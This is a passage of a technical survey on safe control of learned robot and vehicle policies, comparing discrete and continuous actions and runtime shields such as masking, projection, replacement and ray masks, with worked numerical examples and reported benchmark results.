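The spacing of the values matters as well as their number. In *Discretizing Continuous Action Spaces for Optimal Decision Trees*, van der Kuil (2025) searched for the best policy in the form of a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. On a version of the task where a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, nine evenly spaced actions gave a score of 97.5, and nine geometrically spaced ones gave 98.6.

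A tree with $n$ questions has $n+1$ places for an action, so with $|P|$ possible questions and $|A|$ actions, the search covers on the order of $|P|^n |A|^{n+1}$ trees. A tree of depth two has three questions and four places for an action, so doubling the list of actions makes the search 16 times as large. For a tree of fixed size, this growth is polynomial in the number of actions, though van der Kuil calls it exponential.

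He also proposes choosing the list from the actions that a trained continuous controller takes in simulation. His experiments include no safety constraint. Adding one would require care, because the list might omit full braking, which a good controller rarely uses.

### Three lane-change actions against continuous control

The most direct comparison is in motorway driving. In *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, Wang (2022) trained a policy that outputs an acceleration and a turn rate, with a safety layer that moves unsafe commands to the nearest safe ones. She compared it with an earlier discrete policy from Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. That policy chose between the left lane, the right lane and its current lane, with unsafe choices masked. If no choice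 was safe, a verified cruise control took over.

On recorded German traffic, the continuous policy reached its goal in 93.22 per cent of the test scenarios and the discrete one in 85.7 per cent. Neither caused a collision. Krasowski and colleagues, who cite this result in their survey of provably safe methods, suggest that the coarse division into three actions may explain the difference.

The comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The discrete policy used a separate planner to turn a lane change into a trajectory, and a different safety check, which compared that trajectory with everywhere other vehicles could reach. The two studies also cut the recordings into scenarios of different lengths, about 12.5 seconds in the earlier one and 40 seconds in Wang's. If she took the 85.7 per cent from the earlier study, the test sets differ too.

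In a preliminary test by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, their best algorithm reached the goal in 93.5 per cent of test scenarios with the same lane-change actions but no safety layer. Three actions were therefore enough to reach most goals, and the drop in goals reached with the safety layer probably came from its restrictions on those actions. A longer list of actions might have reduced that drop by offering a safe alternative, such as a slower lane change, but neither study tested a longer list.

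The continuous policy didn't do well everywhere either. In a traffic simulator with interactive scenarios, it reached its goal in 68.78 per cent of cases, compared with 88.01 per cent for a policy without a safety layer. Wang gives no result for the discrete policy in that simulator.

### A type and its parameters

In the lane-changing study, the action "change to the left lane" left the planner to choose the duration, the final speed and the sideways position, and the safety check examined the resulting trajectory. A policy with parameterised actions outputs such numbers itself. For each action type $k$, such as "drive forward" or "turn", the network outputs a score $f_k(x)$ and a list of parameters $p_k(x)$, such as a distance or an angle. The robot executes the top-scoring type with that type's parameters.

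Let $S_k(x)$ be the set of safe parameters for type $k$. The policy is safe on the region $\mathcal{X}$ if

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and every } k:\quad f_k(x) \ge \max_{j \ne k} f_j(x) \;\Rightarrow\; p_k(x) \in S_k(x).$$

This condition includes both basic constraints as special cases. If no type has parameters, $S_k(x)$ only specifies whether type $k$ is allowed, and the condition becomes a ban that counts ties as violations. If there is only one type, the scores no longer matter and the condition reduces to a safe output set.

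Negating the constraint gives the counterexample:

$$\text{for some } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and some } k:\quad f_k(x) \ge f_j(x) \text{ for every } j \ne k \quad\text{and}\quad p_k(x) \notin S_k(x).$$

Suppose a robot with a trailer stands near a wall, where it may drive forward by at most 0.1 metres or turn by at most 0.5 radians. With `Y0` and `Y1` as the scores for driving and turning, `Y2` as the distance and `Y3` as the angle, neither of which can be negative, the query is

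`(assert (or (and (>= Y0 Y1) (>= Y2 0.1)) (and (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y3 0.5))))`

If $S_k$ is a polytope, each of its faces adds one branch, which contains the ranking inequalities for type $k$ and a violation of that face's inequality. The query for the Particle World agent, whose highest output determined both the direction and length of its step, had the same form.

A verifier has to consider the ranking and the parameter together. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1, let driving score $x$ and turning score 0.6, and let the driving distance be $0.2 - 0.2x$ metres. Below $x = 0.5$ the distance exceeds the limit of 0.1, but the robot turns there. It only drives when $x$ is at least 0.6, and then by at most 0.08 metres. A bound on the distance over the whole region gives 0.2 and proves nothing. A counterexample, however, would need

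$$x - 0.6 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.2 - 0.2x) - 0.1 \ge 0$$

at the same input. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.2 and adding the second gives $-0.02 \ge 0$, which is impossible, so the policy is safe.

Parameters can also make a difficult safe set easier to enforce. For a robot facing the obstacle, an engineer can define the action types "pass left", with angles from −0.5 to −0.2, and "pass right", with angles from 0.2 to 0.5. Two extra ReLU layers can keep each angle within its interval, and the robot can still switch sides.

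The same method works for the delivery robot's limit on speed times turn rate. One action type could allow speeds up to 4 with turn rates up to 0.5, and another speeds up to 2 with turn rates up to 1. Together the two boxes contain 89 per cent of the safe left-turn commands, compared with 59 per cent for the best single box. Every type is safe with every parameter the network can output, so no proof about the network is necessary.

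### Robot models that output action tokens

Many recent robot policies are large pretrained models that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Some generate actions the way a language model generates text, by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced SafeDec, a method that enforces safety rules while a robotics foundation model is choosing its tokens. Similar methods already constrain language models, for instance to make sure that they output valid code. Grammar rules apply to the tokens themselves, but the paper points out that a robot's safety rules apply to the states its actions lead to. SafeDec therefore uses an approximate model of the robot's motion to simulate each candidate action. It then tests the predicted states against rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for describing how quantities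 change over time, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle always stays above 0.3 metres".

*SafeDec*, by Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, tests the method on three pretrained navigation policies and describes two variants, hard and robust. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that this kind of method either masks inadmissible actions or gives them less weight. Masking guarantees that the policy never selects an inadmissible action, while reducing the weight only makes that less likely. For example, if forward scores 2 and left scores 1, a policy that samples with softmax drives forward 73 per cent of the time. If forward is inadmissible, subtracting 3 from its score reduces this to 12 per cent, while a mask reduces it to zero.

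Even a mask is only as reliable as the motion model, so the engineer would have to add that model's largest possible error to the 0.3-metre limit.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the model's probability distribution over actions. At every step, a program searches for the closest distribution that satisfies the rules. The resulting guarantee assumes that the motion model is exact and that some policy satisfies the rules from the initial state.

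### Robot models that output continuous commands

For continuous commands, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) adds a layer called ATACOM after an already trained model. The layer uses the robot's state and the safety constraints to convert the model's command into a safe one. It requires a control-affine model of the robot and constraints of the form $g \le 0$, where $g$ is smooth. For example, an engineer can keep the robot's hand outside a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $r$ by using $g = r^2 - \|q - c\|^2$, where $q$ is the hand's position.

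A follow-up, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), concedes that these assumptions are strong but argues that they hold in most practical settings. The robot's lower-level software usually needs the motion model anyway. The constraints are harder to obtain. The researchers generate them automatically for simple manipulation tasks but expect that arbitrary constraints would have to be learned from interaction with the environment.

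*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies safety guidance while the model is still generating the command. The model uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a continuous action in gradual steps. Soh and Lim's result about safe sets with a gap still applies if the guided action depends continuously on the noise and can fall on either side of the gap.

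None of these methods proves anything about the pretrained model itself, which is too large for current verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes FEARL, an architecture that makes part of the policy verifiable. A large module reduces the images and the instruction to a short list of numbers. A separate module combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors, such as lidar distances, and produces the final action. An engineer can verify the second module alone, using a ranking condition or a safe output set, depending on its outputs.

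The numbers from the large module have no fixed physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to a dangerous scene. If their range is limited, the input region can include every possible value, and a proof then holds whatever the camera shows. The policy must then be safe on the sensor readings alone. This works for a rule about distances to walls, but a robot can't use lidar to determine which of two cups contains hot coffee.

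## Enforcing the constraint while the system runs

If a network is too large to verify, or a verifier has found a counterexample, a separate program called a shield can still check each action before the robot carries it out. The shield requires only the set $A_{\text{prov}}(x)$ of actions that it can prove safe in the current state $x$, not a proof about the network. This set comes from a control invariant set, a barrier function or a backup plan. Krasowski and colleagues group shields by how they intervene. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions, projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and replacement substitutes some other safe action.

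### Masking a finite list

For a discrete policy that samples its actions, a mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

$$p'_a = \frac{p_a}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{prov}}(x)} p_b} \;\text{ if } a \in A_{\text{prov}}(x), \qquad p'_a = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The car driving at 10 metres per second, 17 metres from a wall, has four options, −5, −2, 0 and +2, but only −5 and −2 are safe. If the policy gives the options probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the mask changes them to 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 0. Gentle braking is still twice as likely as full braking, because the mask preserves the proportions among safe actions. With the mask, a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action chooses −2. Software usually gets the same result by setting the scores of unsafe actions to minus infinity.

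An algorithm that learns the value of each action also needs the mask in its training rule. The rule estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the next state has an unsafe action worth 10 and a safe one worth 4. The estimate is 4.6 with the mask but 10 without it, because the unmasked rule includes the value of an action that the robot will never be allowed to take.

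### Projection needs a distance

Projection solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\tilde u = \arg\min_{\hat u \in A_{\text{prov}}(x)} \|\hat u - u\|,$$

where $u$ is the proposed command and $\tilde u$ the executed one. If the command breaks a single linear limit $c \cdot u \le d$, the solution is

$$\tilde u = u - \frac{c \cdot u - d}{\|c\|^2}\, c.$$

Suppose the delivery robot has the limit $v + 4\omega \le 5.6$, and the policy proposes a speed of 4 metres per second and a turn rate of 1 radian per second. The weighted sum is 8, which is 2.4 too high. Projection changes the command to a speed of 3.86 and a turn rate of 0.44, so the robot keeps most of its speed but loses more than half of its turn rate.

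That result depends on the units. If the software measures the turn rate in degrees per second, the same formula reduces the speed to 1.61 and leaves the turn almost unchanged. Both commands are safe, but the robot follows a different path under each. The engineer therefore has to decide how large a change in speed counts the same as a given change in turn rate, and define the distance between commands accordingly.

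The labels in a list may have no sensible distance between them. For example, neither left nor right is clearly closer to forward. If the list consists of binned values, we can measure the distance between them, and projection would turn the car's +2 into −2.

### Choosing the replacement

Replacement needs no distance. The shield executes the proposed action if it is safe and a fixed or random alternative $\psi(x)$ if it is not:

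$$\tilde a = a \;\text{ if } a \in A_{\text{prov}}(x), \qquad \tilde a = \psi(x) \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The alternative action can be the output of a fail-safe controller, such as full braking, or a random choice from the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a 2018 shield by Alshiekh and colleagues that receives several actions in order of preference and executes the first safe one. If the policy ranks every action, this shield has the same effect as masking.

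A safe replacement action can still be unhelpful. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields that intervene only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe region. Their shield for discrete actions checks the policy's planned actions for the next $N$ steps, and the robot follows them if they are all safe. Otherwise, the program copies the learned action values for all states the robot could reach within $N+1$ steps. It simulates moves from those states, corrects every unsafe one as the shield would, and updates the copied values with the results. The robot picks its next action from the updated values, and the shield checks that action again.

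The values thus reflect what the shield will permit later, so the robot can turn away from a blocked corridor before entering it. In grid worlds, Jin and colleagues found that even a short horizon could be enough to identify the best path. The method also worked when the environment changed, without retraining. The values converge to the best achievable under the shield only if the environment is static, the model is complete and the horizon covers every reachable state.

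### Masking a continuous range

A continuous controller has no list from which to strike out entries. A mask for it is a map from the whole range of outputs into the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues propose the simplest one, linear rescaling, for which both sets have to be boxes. In one dimension, with a full range from $\ell$ to $h$ and a safe interval from $\ell_s$ to $h_s$, it reads

$$\tilde u = \ell_s + (u - \ell)\,\frac{h_s - \ell_s}{h - \ell}.$$

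Their formulation also requires the two boxes to have the same centre. Without this condition the formula still works, but it shifts the actions as well as squeezing them together.

The ray mask handles safe sets of other shapes. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a generalisation of linear rescaling and credit it to Stolz and colleagues. It draws a ray from a point $c$ inside the safe set through the proposed command. If $\lambda_s$ is the distance along the ray to the edge of the safe set and $\lambda$ the distance to the edge of the full range, then

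$$\tilde u = c + \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda}\,(u - c).$$

The car at 17 metres shows how the methods differ. Suppose its controller can output any acceleration from −5 to 3, of which −5 to −1.26 are safe, and it proposes +1. Linear rescaling gives

$$-5 + (1 + 5) \cdot \frac{3.74}{8} \approx -2.20.$$

For the ray mask, we start the ray at −3.13, the middle of the safe interval. The table also shows what happens to a proposed −3, which was already safe, and how much choice the car has one second after the proposal of +1.

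| Method | +1 becomes | −3 becomes | Safe accelerations one second after +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −1.26 | −3 | only −5 |
| Replacement by full braking | −5 | −3 | −5 to 1.23 |
| Linear rescaling | −2.20 | −4.07 | −5 to −3.36 |
| Ray mask | −1.87 | −3.09 | −5 to −3.93 |

Projection and replacement change only unsafe actions, while both continuous masks can also change safe ones. Linear rescaling makes the car brake a third harder than proposed, without improving safety. The ray mask changes safe actions less, and it leaves proposals below −3.13 unchanged because the full range in that direction is safe.

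Projection stays closest to the proposal but leaves no margin, so the car has to brake at full strength in the next second. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly made the safe set very small. A command on the edge of the safe set is also sensitive to rounding. The exact limit in this example is −1.264, and a car that brakes at 1.26 instead needs 9 millimetres more room than it has.

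A gap in the safe set causes a different problem for each method. If steering angles between −0.2 and 0.2 lead into an obstacle, projection replaces 0.01 with 0.2 and −0.01 with −0.2. The executed command can therefore jump across the gap, which the network's own output can't do, but sensor noise may make it jump back at the next step. A continuous mask can't jump, so it has to map the whole range into one side of the gap, and the robot always passes on that side.

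### Action aliasing

Projection can also interfere with learning. For the car, the actions −1, +1 and +3 all become −1.26. They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training data shows that −1 was nearly right and +3 was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

With several outputs, projection removes only part of the information. The delivery robot's commands $(4, 1)$ and $(3.93, 0.72)$ both project to $(3.86, 0.44)$ because they lie on the same line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. Commands on other such lines project to other points, so the policy can still learn where along the edge its output should be. At a corner, projection removes this information too. If the safe set is a box with limits of 2 and 1, every command that exceeds both limits becomes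 $(2, 1)$.

How this affects training depends on where the training program places the shield. One option is to treat it as part of the environment. A second network, the critic, then learns to estimate the value of each proposed action, and training adjusts the policy's output in the direction that raises this estimate. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the true value is constant along each of the aliased lines, so a perfect critic would not push the output along them towards the safe set. An imperfect critic's estimates aren't exactly constant along these lines, and its errors can help move the output towards the safe set.

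The other option is to treat the shield as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, and the program computes how the executed action responds to a change in the proposed one. For an aliased proposal, this response is zero in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. In the car's case, changing the proposal from +1 to +0.9 leaves the executed action at −1.26, so the derivative is zero however good the critic is.

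Placing the shield in the environment or in the policy gives the same best achievable performance, and for some algorithms with sampled actions the training updates are identical. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two placements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management. With TD3, an algorithm that trains a deterministic controller, the shield in the environment did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the shield in the policy had a slight advantage. Several runs with the shield in the policy never converged.

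### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy for a shield in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\|u - \tilde u\|^2.$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty is 5.1 for proposing +1 and 10.6 for proposing +2, so training can favor +1. If the shield is part of the policy, the training program can instead add the squared distance to the policy's loss function. This term pulls unsafe proposals only as far as the edge of the safe set, and it doesn't account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the sum of future penalties and can also move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

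Both remedies for the shield in the policy improved TD3 on all four tasks. The second critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The added distance term worked better on navigation, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set. On each task, at least one remedy matched or beat using the shield in the environment and adding a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

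With A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions, penalties clearly improved results on the pendulum and the quadrotor but slightly worsened them in navigation. Large values of the penalty weight $w$ sometimes made results on the pendulum much worse. The main comparison shows only the best of four weights for each method, so an engineer who has to guess the weight should expect somewhat worse results.

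The ray mask avoids aliasing without a penalty. It turns the car's proposals of +1, +2 and +3 into −1.87, −1.57 and −1.26, so each still has its own outcome. A change in the proposal changes the output by only 0.31 times as much. Walter and colleagues used modified versions of the ray mask and projection in simulators that compute exactly how the reward changes with the action. On three control tasks, the shielded policies performed at least as well as policies trained without a shield.

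### The benchmark of 2023

Krasowski and colleagues published the first comparison of all three methods in 2023. The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to stabilise a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained policies with five algorithms, two of them for discrete actions, and ran every configuration with ten random seeds. All shields used the same control invariant set, which made the comparison fair. The replacement method chose a random safe action.

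No shielded policy left the safe set, while the unshielded ones kept violating the constraints even after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Continuous masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

This ranking is surprising because replacement aliases actions even more than projection does. It replaces every unsafe proposal with a draw from the same distribution, regardless of which side of the safe set the proposal fell on. The explanation may be that replacement lets the policy try a wider range of safe actions. Suppose the car's policy samples accelerations with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. With projection, 98.8 per cent of the executed actions are exactly −1.26, and the policy learns almost nothing about the rest of the safe interval. Random replacement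 spreads those samples evenly over the interval.

The training program can also credit the reward to the action the robot executed instead of the one the policy proposed. This helped projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, but a random replacement may be an action the policy would hardly ever choose. A constant penalty for each intervention worked best for both methods. With this penalty, the shielded policies outperformed the average unshielded one on the quadrotor.

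Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation, because small numerical errors often left the optimisation problem without a solution. They tested this on two small tasks in which the goal state is also the safest one. Safety and progress towards the goal conflict more when a robot has to reach between obstacles, and replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one could be a poor choice there.

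### X-Safe on robot arms

In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested a ray mask on robot arms with seven joints. Deriving a formula for the safe joint angles of such an arm is infeasible, but a simulator can quickly check whether a given posture causes a collision. The program samples 1,024 postures around the current one. Where it finds collisions, it cuts away part of the region with flat boundaries, and it repeats this until a statistical test passes. The result is a polytope with at most 2 per cent of its volume in collision, at 99.5 per cent confidence.

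The ray starts at the current posture. Suppose a full step in some direction would change the joint angles by 0.015 radians, but the polytope ends after 0.009. The mask then multiplies every step in that direction by 0.6, so a proposed step of 0.005 becomes 0.003, even though 0.005 was safe. This scaling slows the arm down as it approaches an obstacle.

Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL in a simulation where a pretrained policy had to move a can from one cluttered bin to another. RAIL is a shield that predicts reachable positions with a simplified model of the arm and corrects the policy only when its planned actions would lead to a collision.

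| Shield | Success | Time steps in collision | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | – |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

X-Safe intervened more than twice as often as RAIL but cost the policy only 7 percentage points of success instead of 20. How often a shield intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much it disturbs the task, since many small corrections can do less harm than a few large ones. (The running text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02 per cent.)

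On a real arm, the researchers placed an obstacle in the usual path of another policy and ran each setting 25 times. Without a shield, the arm hit something in every run and succeeded in 52 per cent. With X-Safe, it never collided and succeeded in 44 per cent, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. The two-run difference in success could be chance. The drop in collisions is far too large to be chance, although 25 clean runs are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11 per cent per run.

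The 2 per cent limit applies to the volume of the polytope, not to the action the robot takes. If the policy favours the corner where the collisions lie, its risk is higher than 2 per cent. Beaudin and colleagues therefore add extra samples around the intended movement, and on the real arm they kept commands slightly away from the edge.

### No safe action left

A system that starts in a control invariant set always has a safe action in theory, but a disturbance may exceed its assumed limit, or the solver may fail to find the safe action. All the methods then fail. The masking formula divides by zero, projection has no feasible point, and replacement has no safe action to substitute.

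If a mask sets every score to minus infinity, all the actions tie, and the tie-breaking rule may send the TurtleBot forward. The program should therefore handle this case explicitly.

When a shield can't find a new backup plan, it can keep following the last one it found. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this, or a fail-safe controller, for projection. The engineer also has to specify in advance the least harmful action for cases where no plan exists. For the car, that is full braking, which reduces the impact speed even if it can't prevent the impact.

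A fallback that moves the arm can work better than one that stops it. When X-Safe's statistical test doesn't pass in time, the arm moves towards the centre of the unfinished polytope, away from its boundaries. This happened in about 4 per cent of simulated time steps. When the researchers made the arm stop instead, success fell from 66 to 44 per cent, because the arm got stuck next to obstacles. On the real arm, however, the remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy moved the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback moved it back.

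### A wrong model

A shield tests actions against a model, so an error in the model can let an unsafe action through. Suppose the car's brakes can slow it at only 4 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. After the projected command of −1.26, the car needs 18.9 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 3.9 metres per second. After the linearly rescaled command, it needs 16.5 metres and stops in time. Rescaling happened to leave spare stopping distance that projection had used up, though it wasn't designed to allow for weak brakes.

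An engineer can base the model on the guaranteed braking strength and also have a program compare the model with what happens. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which one monitor masks unsafe actions and another checks whether the observed movements fit the model. In a later version, the program starts with several candidate models, and the safety guarantee holds if at least one of them is correct throughout.

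### Too little time

The methods differ in how much computation they need per decision. Masking has to check every action on the list, while replacement with a fail-safe controller has to check only one. Projection onto a polytope is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in polynomial time, but complicated safe sets lead to much harder problems.

If the check hasn't finished when the robot needs a command, the proposed action may be unsafe, so the robot has to follow a previously verified plan instead. For this reason, X-Safe limits its search to 12 rounds and then uses its fallback.

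Even if a check finishes on time, the state it examined may be out of date by then. If the check takes a tenth of a second, the car travels another metre and is 16 metres from the wall when the command takes effect. The safe limit is then −1.72 instead of −1.26. The shield should therefore predict the system's state at that moment and compute the safe set for it.

### An uncertain state

Sensors give the shield only an approximate state. If $B$ is the set of all states consistent with the observation, an action is safe only if it is safe in every one of them:

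$$A_{\text{prov}}(B) = \bigcap_{x \in B} A_{\text{prov}}(x).$$

Suppose the car measures a distance of 17 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, with possible errors of 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second. The worst case is 16 metres at 10.5 metres per second, which lowers the continuous controller's limit from −1.26 to −2.33 metres per second squared. The discrete policy loses its −2 option and has to brake at full strength, while the minimum braking required of the continuous controller increases by only about 1 metre per second squared.

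The intersection can be empty even if every state in $B$ has safe actions. A robot close to a pillar may have to steer left if the pillar is slightly to the right, and right if it is slightly to the left. If the sensors can't tell which side the pillar is on, no steering angle is safe in both cases. The robot has to slow down before it gets there, so the engineer must include the sensor error when computing the control invariant set. Krasowski and colleagues add that the perception software needs verification too, since the guarantee depends on the software's errors staying within the stated bounds.

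A policy that estimates action values can also take the uncertainty into account when it chooses. Instead of the action with the highest value at the measured state, it takes the one with the highest worst-case value:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{x \in B}\; Q(x, a),$$

where $Q(x,a)$ is the network's estimate. Suppose driving forward is worth 7 at the measured state but anywhere from 2 to 9 over $B$, while turning left is worth 4.5 and always between 4 and 5. The ordinary rule picks forward, and the worst-case rule picks left. Computing the exact minimum is as hard as verification, so a program uses the lower bounds that a verifier obtains by bound propagation. A discrete policy needs one such bound per action. For a continuous controller, the program would have to search over all commands, with a new bound for each one it tries.

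The rule protects against errors in the observation but not in the values. If the network wrongly estimates that driving into a wall is worth between 8 and 9, the rule still selects it. The rule guarantees safety only if the choice is limited to $A_{\text{prov}}(B)$.

### Shielding only where verification failed

A shield that checks every decision does a lot of unnecessary work, because most policies are safe in most states. Corsi and colleagues, who trained the Particle World agents, therefore combine shielding with verification. Before the robot runs, verification tools divide the input region into parts where the policy is provably safe and parts where it may not be. The program then merges the possibly unsafe parts into a compact description and activates the shield only when the current input lies in one of them. The method works for both discrete and continuous actions, since it requires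 only knowing where the constraint holds.

If the shield takes 50 milliseconds, the lookup takes 1, and 5 per cent of the inputs are doubtful, the average decision time falls from 50 milliseconds to 3.5. The longest decision still takes 51 milliseconds, so a robot with a strict deadline needs as fast a processor as before.

The shield may be inactive only on inputs for which the verifier has proved the network safe. It has to stay active on inputs that the verifier left undecided and on those outside the region it examined. An approximate map of the unsafe region is therefore not enough to decide when the shield can be inactive. The map is also specific to one network, so engineers have to recompute it after every retraining.
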